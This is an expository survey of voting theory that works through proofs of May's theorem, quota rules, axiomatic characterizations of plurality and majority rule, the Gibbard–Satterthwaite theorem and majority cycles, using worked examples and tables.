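Without anonymity, exactly four of the 256 rules for three voters and two alternatives are neutral and monotonic: majority rule and the three dictatorships. Suppose a lone dissenter wins at some profile, for example voter 3 at (*a*, *a*, *b*). By monotonicity, *b* still wins if voter 1, voter 2 or both switch to *b*, so *b* wins whenever voter 3 votes for it. By neutrality, the same holds for *a*, so voter 3 is a dictator. If no lone dissenter ever wins, the rule is majority rule.

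### May's theorem

May's 1952 theorem covers any number of voters and allows abstentions and ties. As before, each voter's position is 1, −1 or 0, and so is the result, where 0 means a tie. Majority rule returns the side with more votes, or 0 if the numbers are equal.

Positive responsiveness is stronger than monotonicity. If the result is 0 or 1 and one voter moves towards 1 (from −1 to 0 or 1, or from 0 to 1) while the others don't change their votes, the new result must be 1. A single changed vote therefore has to break a tie. By May's theorem, a rule is decisive, anonymous, neutral and positively responsive if and only if it is majority rule.

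Majority rule clearly has all four properties. The proof of the other direction takes three steps:

1. Suppose both sides have the same number of votes. Reversing every vote leaves these numbers unchanged, so by anonymity the result stays the same. By neutrality the result is reversed. Only 0 is its own opposite, so the result is a tie.
2. Suppose side 1 leads by k votes. If k of its supporters abstained, there would be a tie by step 1. Let them return one at a time. The first to return breaks the tie in favour of side 1, and each of the others keeps it there.
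3. If side −1 leads, reversing every vote gives a profile covered by step 2, so by neutrality the result is −1.

The first step uses the same conflict between anonymity and neutrality that prevents a rule from always choosing a single winner when the number of voters is even, but here the rule can return 0. With four voters and no abstentions, six of the sixteen profiles are ties.

When nobody may abstain and the number of voters is odd, there is no tied profile to start from. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) gives an argument that also covers this case. Suppose that *b* has two votes out of five but wins, alone or in a tie. If one supporter of *a* switches to *b*, then *b* must win alone with three votes. But the new tally is the old one with the names exchanged, so by neutrality *a* must be among the winners. This contradiction means that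 *b* cannot win with fewer votes. The argument uses only voters who switch from one side to the other, so May's theorem needs only a weaker form of positive responsiveness that applies to such switches.

If we allow ties and replace positive responsiveness with plain monotonicity, more rules satisfy the axioms. Each has a threshold q above half the votes, and an outcome wins if it gets at least q votes. Otherwise there is a tie. With three voters and no abstentions, q = 2 gives majority rule, q = 3 gives a tie unless the vote is unanimous, and q = 4 always gives a tie. Manning (2025) states May's theorem in this form in *A tour of social choice theory*, but calls plain monotonicity "positive responsiveness". Majority rule has the fewest ties of these rules. If ties are not allowed, it is the only such rule for an odd number of voters, and no such rule exists for an even number.

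None of the four conditions follows from the other three, since each has a rule that fails it alone.

| Condition that fails | Rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Majority rule, but at equal votes the group adopts both outcomes | A 1–1 vote has two results |
| Anonymity | Majority rule, but voter 1's vote counts twice | (1, −1, 0) gives 1, and (−1, 1, 0) gives −1 |
| Neutrality | Outcome 1 needs more than two-thirds of the votes cast and ties at exactly two-thirds | A 1–1 vote gives −1, and still does when both voters switch sides |
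| Positive responsiveness | An outcome wins only if everyone votes for it, and otherwise there is a tie | (1, −1, −1) is a tie, and so is (1, 1, −1) |

### Quota rules

Many groups favour one of two outcomes, for example by requiring a large majority to change a constitution. Under a quota rule, x wins if at least q voters vote for it, and otherwise y wins. If everyone votes and the rule must return a single winner, quota rules are exactly the anonymous and monotonic rules. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for x matters. Monotonicity means that if x wins with some number of votes, it also wins with any larger number, so q is the smallest number with which it wins. For n voters, q can be any whole number from 0 to n + 1, which gives n + 2 rules. With three voters, five of the sixteen anonymous rules are quota rules.

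If q = 0, x always wins, and if q = n + 1, it never does. Sovereignty excludes only these two constant rules. Idempotence requires x to win with n votes and lose with none, so it also restricts q to between 1 and n. Sovereignty is in general weaker than idempotence, but they are equivalent for anonymous and monotonic rules on two outcomes. Inclusiveness is also equivalent to them here, because a voter can change the result when exactly q − 1 others vote for x.

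Outcome x needs q votes to win, while y needs n − q + 1, just enough to keep x below its quota. In a chamber of 100 members, for example, a quota of 60 lets 41 members block a proposal. Neutrality requires the two numbers to be equal, so q = (n + 1)/2, which is majority rule and is a whole number only if n is odd. If n is even, the nearest quotas are n/2 and n/2 + 1. Under either one, a simple majority decides, but an equal split always goes to x under the first and always to y under the second.

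### Plurality from vote-for-one ballots

May suggested that a group could decide among more than two outcomes by deciding between each pair. Arrow objected that this works only if the pairwise results are transitive, meaning that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. Majority results can form a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Arrow also pointed out that several methods satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two outcomes, including plurality and the Borda rule, and thought that a full list would be hard to find.

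Goodin and List studied rules under which each voter names one outcome or abstains, and the result may be a tie among several outcomes. They showed that plurality, with all ties left standing, is the only such rule that accepts every profile and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness here requires that if an outcome is winning or tied for the win, and one or more voters switch to it from some other outcome, it wins alone.

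The proof compares a tally with the one obtained by exchanging two outcomes. Suppose *a* has four votes, *b* has six and *c* has three, and *a* is among the winners. If two voters switch from *b* to *a*, the totals become six, four and three, and by positive responsiveness *a* wins alone. But exchanging the names *a* and *b* in the original tally gives the same totals, so by neutrality *b* must be among the winners, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that an outcome with fewer votes than another cannot win. If several outcomes share the highest total, exchanging any two of them leaves the tally unchanged, so either all of them win or none does. Some outcome must win, so all of them do.

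The condition excludes rules under which an outcome can lose because it gained votes. With five voters and three outcomes, every anonymous and neutral rule that always picks a single winner has this defect. Plurality avoids it by returning two winners when the votes split 2–2–1.

The result depends on the ballot. With approval ballots, approval voting meets the same conditions by electing the outcome with the most marks. So does a variant in which each mark counts for half if the voter marks two outcomes. To exclude the variant, Goodin and List strengthen anonymity. They imagine each voter filling in a separate slip for every outcome and dropping it into that outcome's box. After each box is shuffled, nobody can tell which marks came from the same voter, so the rule cannot give some marks less weight. With this stronger anonymity, approval voting is the only rule that qualifies.

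### Plurality from ranking ballots

With ranking ballots, positive responsiveness no longer singles out plurality, and plurality fails the version in which any rise in the ranking breaks a tie. Yeh proved in 2008 that plurality is the only set-valued rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, efficiency, tops-only and reinforcement. Tops-only means that the result depends only on the voters' first choices. Reinforcement, also called consistency, means that if some outcomes win in both of two separate groups of voters, exactly those outcomes win when the groups vote together. *Multi-winner rules analogous to the Plurality rule* (Gassi and Steffen, 2024) builds on Yeh's theorem.

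Tops-only and efficiency imply that an outcome that no voter ranks first cannot win. Under tops-only, the lower ranks do not affect the result, so every voter can move that outcome to last place. All voters then prefer any outcome with a first place to the one ranked last, and efficiency excludes the latter. So if several outcomes have one first place each and the others have none, anonymity and neutrality require exactly those outcomes to tie.

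Reinforcement then settles every other profile. Suppose seven voters give *a* four first places, *b* two and *c* one. Divide the voters into four groups:

| Group | First choices | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| 3 | *a* | *a* |
| 4 | *a* | *a* |

*a* is the only outcome that wins in every group, so by reinforcement it is the only winner when the groups vote together. Any profile can be divided like this, and the outcomes that win in every group are always the ones that the most voters rank first.

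The theorem needs both new axioms. The Borda rule satisfies every axiom except tops-only. Electing every outcome that at least one voter ranks first satisfies every axiom except reinforcement.

Efficiency, however, can be weakened. *A Characterization of the Plurality Rule* (Sekiguchi 2012) replaces it with faithfulness, which requires only that a lone voter's favourite wins. This is enough with three outcomes. Suppose *c* could win when one voter ranks *a* first and another ranks *b* first. If a third voter who ranks *c* first joins them, *c* must win alone by reinforcement. But each outcome now has one first place, so all three must tie. This contradiction excludes the rule for two voters that elects the outcome neither of them ranked first.

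*Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) also does not assume tops-only. Its axioms are anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and a condition on clones, which are outcomes that every voter ranks next to each other. The clone condition requires that the winners stay the same when a new outcome is added directly below an existing one on every ballot. By Young's 1975 theorem, the first three axioms allow only scoring rules, possibly with further scores to break ties.

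The clone condition then fixes the scores. Suppose two voters submit *ab* and *ba*, so that *a* and *b* tie. Adding a clone *a*′ directly below *a* changes the ballots to *aa*′*b* and *baa*′. If the three ranks are worth s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, *a* has s₁ + s₂ and *b* has s₁ + s₃. They must still tie, so s₂ = s₃. The clone has s₂ + s₃ and must lose, so s₁ is larger than s₂. Only first places count, so the rule is plurality. The Borda rule fails the condition. If two voters submit *ab* and three submit *ba*, *b* wins by three points to two, but after *a*′ is added directly below *a* on every ballot, *a* wins by seven points to six.

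This is a surprising argument for plurality, which has a reputation for splitting the vote between similar candidates. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), *a* beats *b* by 62 votes to 38. Then a clone of *a* enters and takes 34 of the 62 votes, leaving *a* with 28, so *b* wins. Goto's condition does not cover this case because it applies only when every voter prefers the original to the clone.

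### Majority rule with more than two outcomes

Another natural extension of majority rule is to elect the Condorcet winner, the outcome that beats every other outcome in a head-to-head majority vote, whenever one exists. *Positively Responsive Collective Choice Rules and Majority Rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2018) shows that May's conditions lead to this rule once a fourth condition links votes on different sets of outcomes.

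That condition, Nash independence, comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. It requires the set of winners to stay the same if some losing outcomes drop out. For rankings without ties, Horan and colleagues define positive responsiveness to mean that if a winner x rises above y on one voter's ballot, x still wins, y does not, and no previous loser becomes a winner.

Their theorem concerns profiles in which no voter is indifferent between two outcomes and a Condorcet winner exists. On these profiles, the only set-valued rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Nash independence elects the Condorcet winner alone. Suppose *c* is the Condorcet winner but the rule elects at least one rival, with or without *c*.

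- If there is just one rival x, remove every outcome except x and *c*. By Nash independence x still wins, but by May's theorem *c* beats x and must win alone.
- If there are two rivals, x and y, some voter ranks both above *c* or both below it. Otherwise, the voters who prefer *c* to x would be exactly those who prefer y to *c*, and *c* could not have a majority against both. On that voter's ballot, raise the lower rival past the higher one without passing *c*. This leaves one rival, and *c* is still the Condorcet winner.
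- If there are more, choose any voter. Raise the lowest of the rivals above *c* to the top of that ballot, and the lowest of those below *c* to the place just under *c*. Each eliminates the rivals it passes, so at most two remain.

If the rule must also cover profiles without a Condorcet winner, the four conditions become incompatible. For strict rankings, no rule satisfies them if there are at least three voters and three outcomes, and at least four voters or four outcomes. For four voters and three outcomes, let the ballots be *xyz*, *yzx*, *zxy* and *xyz*. Head to head, x beats y by 3–1, y beats z by 3–1, and x ties with z. If z were among the winners, it would win alone after the first voter moved it to the top. By Nash independence it would then win alone against y, but that vote is tied 2–2, so z loses. If x and y both won, they would tie head to head, but x beats y. If y won alone,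 it would beat x, but it loses to x. If x won alone, it would win alone against z, with which it ties, so no result is possible.

With exactly three voters and three outcomes, there is a rule that satisfies all four conditions for strict rankings. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and all three outcomes otherwise.

Holliday and Pacuit give up Nash independence and obtain a rule for every election with three candidates. They combine anonymity, neutrality and weak positive responsiveness with four other conditions:

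- A new voter who ranks a winner first cannot make it lose.
- If *a* wins alone without *b* and beats *b* head-to-head, *a* still wins after *b* enters, unless *b* itself wins.
- Duplicating every ballot does not make a winner lose.
- Adding one ballot for each possible ranking does not make a winner lose.

Any rule that meets all of these must choose among the Minimax winners, the candidates whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it always wins. If *a* beats *b* by 10 votes, *b* beats *c* by 8 and *c* beats *a* by 6, then *a* wins. Holliday and Pacuit also show that their list does not need anonymity, because the other conditions imply the majority result between two candidates.

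In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin defend majority rule without assuming positive responsiveness. They use five axioms: efficiency, anonymity, neutrality, a form of independence from losing outcomes, and a single winner in almost every case. Majority rule satisfies all five for the widest range of possible rankings. Horan and colleagues doubt the last two axioms. They consider ties legitimate when voters are evenly divided, and they think a tied set of winners should be treated as a unit when losing outcomes drop out, as it is under Nash independence.

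### Is positive responsiveness too strong?

These theorems depend most on positive responsiveness. The rule that always declares a tie among all outcomes satisfies every other condition in both May's theorem and Holliday and Pacuit's. A group might reject positive responsiveness because it wants more than a bare majority before it acts in either direction. Symmetric supermajority rules require this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the rules that fail positive responsiveness. Such a group still needs some way to proceed when neither side reaches the threshold. If it must always choose one of two outcomes and the number of voters is odd, plain monotonicity is enough to single out majority rule, so the objection applies only where ties are acceptable.

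With more than two outcomes, the strength of the condition matters more. In one common version, a winner that rises at all on any ballot must become the sole winner. Horan and colleagues give a case in which this is too strong. Two voters submit *xzy* and *yxz*, and the group elects x and y, neither of which loses a head-to-head vote. If the first voter changes to *xyz*, y rises only above z, which was not winning, and the voters remain evenly split between x and y. The common version would make y the sole winner, while Horan and colleagues' weaker version allows the tie to remain. Holliday and Pacuit find that the common version also conflicts with the stronger form of protection against spoilers, in which *a* need only be among the winners before *b* enters.

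### Should the lower ranks count?

The older objection to plurality is that it ignores everything except first choices. In Zwicker's example with 303 voters, plurality elects *a*, which most of them rank last, although *b* is the Condorcet winner. Horan and colleagues object to Goodin and List's theorem because first choices alone may not reveal what the group prefers. The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that the number of voters who consider a candidate the worst matters as much as the number who consider them the best.

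Goodin and List reply that this criticism applies to the ballot, not to the way officials count it. If voters name only one outcome, the officials see 102, 101 and 100 votes, which do not show that *b* would beat both rivals. The requirement to elect a Condorcet winner cannot be stated for such ballots. Borda likewise complained that voters could not express their opinions fully. Goodin and List do not defend vote-for-one ballots as ideal, but mention that such ballots demand little of voters and may concentrate support on a few candidates. In California's 2003 recall election, 135 candidates stood to replace the governor, and five of them received 98 per cent of the votes.

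This reply does not work when voters submit rankings, because the officials then have the information and plurality discards it. Yeh's theorem does not justify discarding it, since the tops-only axiom assumes that the lower ranks are irrelevant. Goto's theorem is a better defence because it derives their irrelevance from other axioms. However, it relies on reinforcement, which no rule satisfies if it elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one.

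Nine voters are enough to show that reinforcement can conflict with electing the Condorcet winner. Three of them submit *acb*, *acb* and *cab*, so *a* is their Condorcet winner. The other six submit *abc*, *bca* and *cab* twice each, and by anonymity and neutrality all three outcomes tie. Reinforcement therefore requires *a* to win alone when all nine vote. Plurality elects *a*, with four first places against three for *c* and two for *b*. But *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 5–4, so *c* is the Condorcet winner among the nine. Holliday and Pacuit take such conflicts as a reason to doubt reinforcement, because the six ballots, though tied on their own, contain 4–2 majorities that matter once other voters join.

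## How strategy-proofness ties sovereignty to idempotence

The theorems so far treat every ballot as sincere, but voters sometimes do better by lying. Suppose the committee of three uses plurality with the tie-breaking order *a*, *b*, *c*, and voters 1, 2 and 3 name *a*, *b* and *c* respectively, so *a* wins. If voter 3 prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*, voter 3 does better by naming *b*, which makes *b* win. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ballot.

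Whether a rule is strategy-proof depends on the preferences that voters may have. Let D be the set of admissible preferences, each with a single best outcome, so that an honest voter has exactly one vote-for-one ballot to cast. A rule f is strategy-proof for D if, for every voter i, every preference in D with best outcome x, every list s of the other voters' ballots and every outcome z,

f(x, s) is at least as good for voter i as f(z, s).

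With ranking ballots, the honest ballot is the voter's whole ranking, and the condition is otherwise the same. Enlarging D makes the condition stricter.

### Switching voters one at a time

A strategy-proof and sovereign rule is idempotent, provided that for every outcome y some admissible preference has y as its unique best outcome. By sovereignty, some profile (x₁, …, xₙ) leads to y. Suppose voter 1 names y instead of x₁ while the others keep their ballots. If the result were no longer y, a voter whose favourite is y could get y by naming x₁ but not by voting honestly, which would violate strategy-proofness. So the result is still y. Switching the other voters to y one at a time, by the same argument, gives f(y, …, y) = y.

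Idempotence always implies sovereignty, and for strategy-proof rules the converse also holds. So a sovereign rule that is not idempotent gives some voter a reason to lie. For example, under the rule x + y mod 3, two voters who both name 1 get 2, but either of them could get 1 by naming 0.

The result can fail without the proviso. Suppose *a* is always everyone's favourite, and the rule elects whatever voter 1 names, except that it elects *c* if voter 1 names *b*, and *b* if voter 1 names *c*. Every outcome is possible, and nobody can gain by lying, since an honest voter 1 always gets *a*. But if all voters name *b*, the rule elects *c*, which violates idempotence. The proof breaks down because no admissible voter wants *b* most.

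### Why monotonicity does the same work

With ranking ballots, strong monotonicity can replace strategy-proofness in this argument. A rule is strongly monotonic if a winner still wins after ballots change, as long as no voter moves it below an outcome that voter had ranked below it. Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that, when all strict rankings are admissible, a rule has this property if and only if it is strategy-proof. Muller (1982), in *Stability of Aggregation Procedures, Ultrafilters, and Simple Games*, calls the property Strong Positive Association.

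Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a short proof that strategy-proofness implies monotonicity. Suppose *a* wins, and one voter replaces the ranking L with a ranking L′ that keeps *a* above everything it was above in L. If some other alternative *b* now won, a voter whose true ranking is L could get *b* by submitting L′, so strategy-proofness requires L to place *a* above *b*. Then L′ does too. But a voter whose true ranking is L′ could get *a* instead of *b* by submitting L, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

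For the converse, Baryshnikov and Root (2023), in *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, suppose that a voter with ranking L gets *a* by voting honestly but could get *b*, which L ranks higher, by submitting L′. Let L* be L with *b* moved to the top. Replacing L with L* moves nothing from below *a* to above it, so by monotonicity *a* wins under L*. Replacing L′ with L* moves nothing above *b*, so *b* also wins under L*, a contradiction.

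One half of the proof requires the ranking L′ to be admissible as a true preference, and the other requires L* to be admissible as a ballot. *The Relation between Monotonicity and Strategy-Proofness* therefore gives a separate condition on the admissible preferences for each direction.

Under this monotonicity, sovereignty implies unanimity, because an outcome that wins at some profile also wins whenever everyone ranks it first. Unanimity and monotonicity together imply efficiency. If *b* won when everyone preferred *c* to *b*, it would still win after every voter moved *c* to the top, but unanimity requires *c* to win there. For strategy-proof rules on strict rankings, sovereignty, unanimity and efficiency are therefore equivalent.

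If voters may be indifferent, strategy-proofness and sovereignty do not guarantee efficiency, even with two outcomes, as Lahiri and Pramanik (2017) point out in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives*. For example, the rule that elects *a* if voter 1 strictly prefers it and *b* otherwise is strategy-proof and sovereign, and it elects any outcome that everyone strictly prefers. But if voter 1 is indifferent and everyone else prefers *a*, it elects *b*, which is inefficient.

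### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When there are three or more outcomes and voters may submit any strict ranking, the only strategy-proof and sovereign rules are the dictatorships. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved this independently. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the theorem without assuming sovereignty. In this version, every single-valued rule for ranking ballots either can be manipulated, or always chooses one voter's favourite among the outcomes that can win, or has at most two outcomes that can win.

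Using a different kind of ballot does not help, because Gibbard's 1973 proof covers game forms, in which each participant chooses from any set of moves, not necessarily rankings. Only trivial game forms guarantee that every participant, whatever their preferences, has a move that is best no matter what the others do.

Reny's proof uses monotonicity, which follows from strategy-proofness alone, and unanimity, which also requires sovereignty. The table shows the proof's stages for three outcomes, where *abc* again means that *a* is first, *b* second and *c* third.

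| Stage | Voters before k | Voter k | Voters after k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *bac* | *abc* | *acb* | *a* |
| 2 | *bca* | *abc* | *cab* | *a* |
| 3 | *cba* | *acb* | *cab* | *a* |
| 4 | *cba* | *acb* | *cba* | *a* |

1. Let every voter submit *acb*. By unanimity, *a* wins. Now raise *b* to the top of voter 1's ballot, then voter 2's, and so on. By monotonicity, the winner can change only when *b* passes *a*, and only to *b*. When *b* is at the top of every ballot, it wins by unanimity, so for some voter k the winner changes as *b* passes *a* on k's ballot. Stage 1 is the profile just before that happens.
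2. Stage 2 lowers *a* on the other voters' ballots. Suppose first that voter k submits *bac*. Then *b* wins at stage 1, and it also wins at stage 2, because nothing has moved past *b*. If k returns to *abc*, only the order of *a* and *b* on one ballot changes, so the winner is *a* or *b*. If it were *b*, then *b* would also win at stage 1, where *a* wins. So *a* wins at stage 2.
3. At stage 3, *a* is above the same outcomes on each ballot as before, so it still wins.
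4. At stage 4, the voters after k swap *a* and *b*, so the winner is *a* or *b*. But everyone ranks *c* above *b*, so by efficiency *b* cannot win.
5. Every voter except k now ranks *a* last, and it wins anyway. From here the voters can move to any profile where k ranks *a* first without placing *a* below anything it was above. So *a* wins whenever k ranks it first. The same argument gives every outcome such a voter, and it must be the same voter each time, since otherwise two outcomes could both have to win.

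The proof uses sovereignty at steps 1 and 4, through unanimity and efficiency. Under a constant rule, which is monotonic but not sovereign, raising *b* never changes the winner, so there is no voter k. Step 3 uses a third outcome, so the proof stops there if there are only two.

The theorem extends to strategy-proof rules that are not sovereign, provided at least three outcomes can win. Suppose two ballots rank the possible winners in the same order and differ only in where they place the other outcomes. If switching between these ballots changed the winner, a voter with one of the two rankings would gain by submitting the other, which strategy-proofness rules out. So the placement of outcomes that can never win does not affect the result. The rule is in effect a sovereign rule on the set of possible winners, and by the theorem it has a dictator.

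Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, show that the theorem still holds when restricted to profiles where no outcome is worse than another for every voter. Voters at such a profile never all share a favourite, so unanimity imposes no requirement. It is still enough to assume that three outcomes can win.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is closely related to Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that return a group ranking. Reny proves both side by side in the same five steps. Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (2009) derives Gibbard–Satterthwaite from Arrow's theorem in a form that a computer can check, and *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root* (2025) derives both from a single principle.

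### Two possible winners

A dictatorship is not anonymous, so no anonymous strategy-proof rule for two or more voters can have three or more possible winners. Neutrality implies sovereignty, so with ranking ballots and at least three outcomes, the neutral strategy-proof rules are exactly the dictatorships, without any separate assumption about which outcomes can win.

Without neutrality or sovereignty, more rules remain. For example, a group with an odd number of voters can fix two outcomes, *a* and *b*, in advance and elect whichever of the two more voters rank higher. If a voter prefers *b* to *a*, lying can only change the result from *b* to *a*, so the rule is strategy-proof. It is also anonymous and inclusive, but no outcome other than *a* and *b* can win.

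Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On Voting Rules Satisfying False-Name-Proofness and Participation*, write that by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem an anonymous and strategy-proof rule must be constant. They infer that a rule must also be constant if no voter can gain by casting extra ballots under other names. The rule that elects *b* if everyone prefers it to *a*, and *a* otherwise, refutes both claims. It is anonymous and strategy-proof, and extra ballots can only change the result from *b* to *a*, which nobody wants when everyone prefers *b*. Their impossibility theorem for neutral rules does not depend on this mistake.

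For the committee of three, one can count all the strategy-proof rules when every strict ranking is admissible.

| Outcomes that can win | Vote-for-one ballots | Ranking ballots |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 0 | 54, of which 9 are anonymous |
| Three | 3 | 3 |

With ranking ballots, a strategy-proof rule whose only possible winners are *a* and *b* depends only on which voters prefer *a* to *b*, and additional support for *a* can never make *a* lose. There are 18 such rules for each of the three pairs: three quota rules, three in which one voter chooses between *a* and *b*, and twelve others, such as electing *a* if voter 1 or voter 2 prefers it. Together with the three constants and the three full dictatorships, this makes 60 strategy-proof rules out of about 10¹⁰³ possible rules. Twelve of the 60 are anonymous, the nine in the table and the three constants.

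The count assumes strict rankings. If voters may be indifferent between *a* and *b*, they can affect the result through their ranking of *c* with no motive to do so, which allows many more rules. Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020) study this case in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*. Indifference also gives other voters some influence under a dictatorship. Gibbard describes a "prime henchman" who chooses among the outcomes that the dictator likes equally well.

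### Why vote-for-one ballots leave less

With vote-for-one ballots and at least three outcomes, an anonymous strategy-proof rule must be constant. Suppose a committee of three decides between *a* and *b* by majority, ignores votes for *c*, and elects *a* if the two are tied. At (*a*, *b*, *c*), *a* wins. If voter 3 ranks the outcomes *c*, *b*, *a*, voting for *b* would elect it. The honest ballot names only *c*, so it cannot express the preference for *b* over *a*. Voter 3's best ballot, whatever the others do, is a dishonest vote for *b*.

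No other way of counting votes for *c* avoids the problem. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and the ballots of everyone except voter i are fixed. If i names x and some other outcome u wins, no other ballot from i can change the result. If one led to v instead, a voter who ranks x first and v above u would gain by casting it. So, with the others' ballots fixed, either i has no influence or i gets whatever i names.

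Now suppose that voter i has full control when another voter, j, names *a*. If i names *b*, then *b* wins. Since j named *a* and did not get it, j has no influence, so *b* wins whatever j names. Likewise, if i names *c*, then *c* wins whatever j names. Whatever j does, then, voter i can obtain either *b* or *c*, and so has influence, which means full control. Applying this argument to each of the other voters in turn shows that i is a dictator. If no voter ever has control, the rule is constant.

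The strategy-proof rules are thus the constant rules and the dictatorships, as Vannucci also concludes in *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules*. Sovereignty is needed only to exclude the constant rules. The proof requires a third outcome, because with two, *b* is the only outcome voter i could be sure of obtaining.

Vannucci (2013), in *On two-valued nonsovereign strategy-proof voting rules*, shows that a rule with exactly two possible winners is strategy-proof only if voters with any influence cannot name other outcomes. Majority rule therefore becomes strategy-proof again if the ballot lists only *a* and *b*. Voters whose favourite is *c* must then say which of the two they prefer.

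### Fewer preferences, or some chance

The theorem also depends on which rankings are admissible. With three outcomes, excluding a single ranking is enough to allow a strategy-proof rule that is not a dictatorship. Suppose each voter names one outcome, and the group elects *b* if anyone names it, otherwise *c* if anyone names it, and *a* only if everyone names *a*. This rule is anonymous and idempotent. Only voters who rank the outcomes *a*, *b*, *c* could gain by lying. If the others name only *a* and *c*, with at least one vote for *c*, such a voter could elect *b* instead of *c* by naming *b*.

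If this one ranking is inadmissible, the rule is strategy-proof. Berga, Moreno and Nicolò (2021) prove in *Undominated rules with three alternatives in an almost unrestricted domain* that when exactly one ranking of three outcomes is excluded, only one rule is anonymous and strategy-proof, can elect every outcome, and uses only first choices. Under this rule, one vote for *b* outweighs any number of votes for *a* or *c*. Basili and colleagues instead assume single-peaked preferences over their systems of thresholds. This assumption excludes more rankings but allows simple majority.

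A group can also accept every ranking and use chance. Gibbard's 1977 paper describes a scheme that draws two outcomes at random and chooses between them by majority vote. With an odd number of voters, the scheme is anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof. But if all voters rank *x* first, *x* wins only if it is drawn, which happens with probability two thirds when there are three outcomes.

That scheme is not sovereign either, if sovereignty means that each outcome is certain to win at some profile. The switching argument also works for lotteries. If some profile makes y certain and a voter then moves y to the top, y must remain certain, since otherwise a voter whose favorite is y would gain by returning to the old ballot. So if a strategy-proof lottery makes y certain at some profile, it does so whenever everyone ranks y first. Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof scheme of this kind is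 a lottery over rules under which either only one voter has any influence or only two outcomes can win. If the scheme never elects an outcome that everyone likes less than another, it is a lottery over dictatorships.

### Two outcomes and an odd number of voters

With two outcomes, a vote-for-one ballot expresses a complete strict preference, and strategy-proofness is the same as monotonicity. A voter who prefers *a* can gain from naming *b* only if that turns a win for *b* into a win for *a*, which monotonicity forbids. The anonymous and strategy-proof rules are therefore the quota rules. With an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only neutral one. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) start from this result in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* and study rules that return rankings, for which anonymity and neutrality often conflict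 when there are more than two outcomes.

Of the 256 rules for three voters and two outcomes, 254 are sovereign but only 64 are idempotent. Only 20 of the 256 are strategy-proof. Two of these are constant, and the other 18 are both sovereign and idempotent.

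## Rules that decide linked questions one at a time

With two outcomes and an odd number of voters, majority rule meets every condition discussed so far, including strategy-proofness. A group that has to rank three or more outcomes might therefore try to compare them two at a time.

Ranking *a*, *b* and *c* means answering three questions: whether *a* is above *b*, whether *b* is above *c*, and whether *c* is above *a*. Of the eight possible sets of answers, six are rankings, such as yes, yes, no for *abc*. The other two, all yes and all no, are cycles.

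A rule that returns a group ranking is independent if its answer to each question depends only on the voters' answers to that question. This property's full name is independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) treats a ranking as a graph with an arrow from each outcome to every outcome below it. An independent rule decides on each pair of outcomes without using the arrows between other pairs.

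Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies around the time of the vote. Voters 1 and 2 rank four candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and voter 3 ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Under the Borda rule, *x* wins with seven points to *z*'s five. If *y* dies and officials recount without *y*, *x* and *z* tie. This example changes the list of candidates, while independence compares different ballots for the same list. But the Borda rule violates independence too. If *y* lives and voters 1 and 2 move *y* to last place, *x* and *z* tie with seven points each, although nobody has changed how they rank *x* against *z*.

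### Head counts and cycles

Suppose an anonymous, neutral and independent rule turns three voters' rankings into a strict ranking. Independence means that whether *a* ends up above *b* depends only on which voters rank *a* above *b*. Anonymity means that only the number of those voters matters, and neutrality means that the same number has the same effect for every pair. So the rule is determined by whether three votes beat none and whether two votes beat one.

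With the ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, two voters place *a* above *b*, two place *b* above *c*, and two place *c* above *a*. The group's answers form a cycle if two votes beat one, and the opposite cycle if one vote beats two. Neither is a ranking, so no such rule exists. The argument does not need idempotence.

The rotational symmetry of these ballots prevents anonymous and neutral rules from choosing a single winner, and independence extends the problem to profiles without any symmetry. Two voters with opposite rankings add one vote to each side of every question, so adding *abc* and *cba* to the three ballots gives a 3–2 vote on every question, although no renaming of the outcomes leaves the five ballots unchanged. For five voters and three outcomes, there are 6⁴² anonymous and neutral rules that return a strict ranking, but none of them satisfies independence. No such rule satisfies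 it for any larger odd number of voters either. The same holds for even numbers, because the voters can split equally on a pair.

Clashes between anonymity and neutrality alone become rare in large electorates, but majority cycles do not. With three voters and three outcomes, 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6 per cent) give a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this share grows with the number of voters and outcomes. For three outcomes, it approaches about 8.8 per cent as the number of voters grows. These figures assume that all rankings are equally likely, and even small systematic departures can make cycles much rarer.

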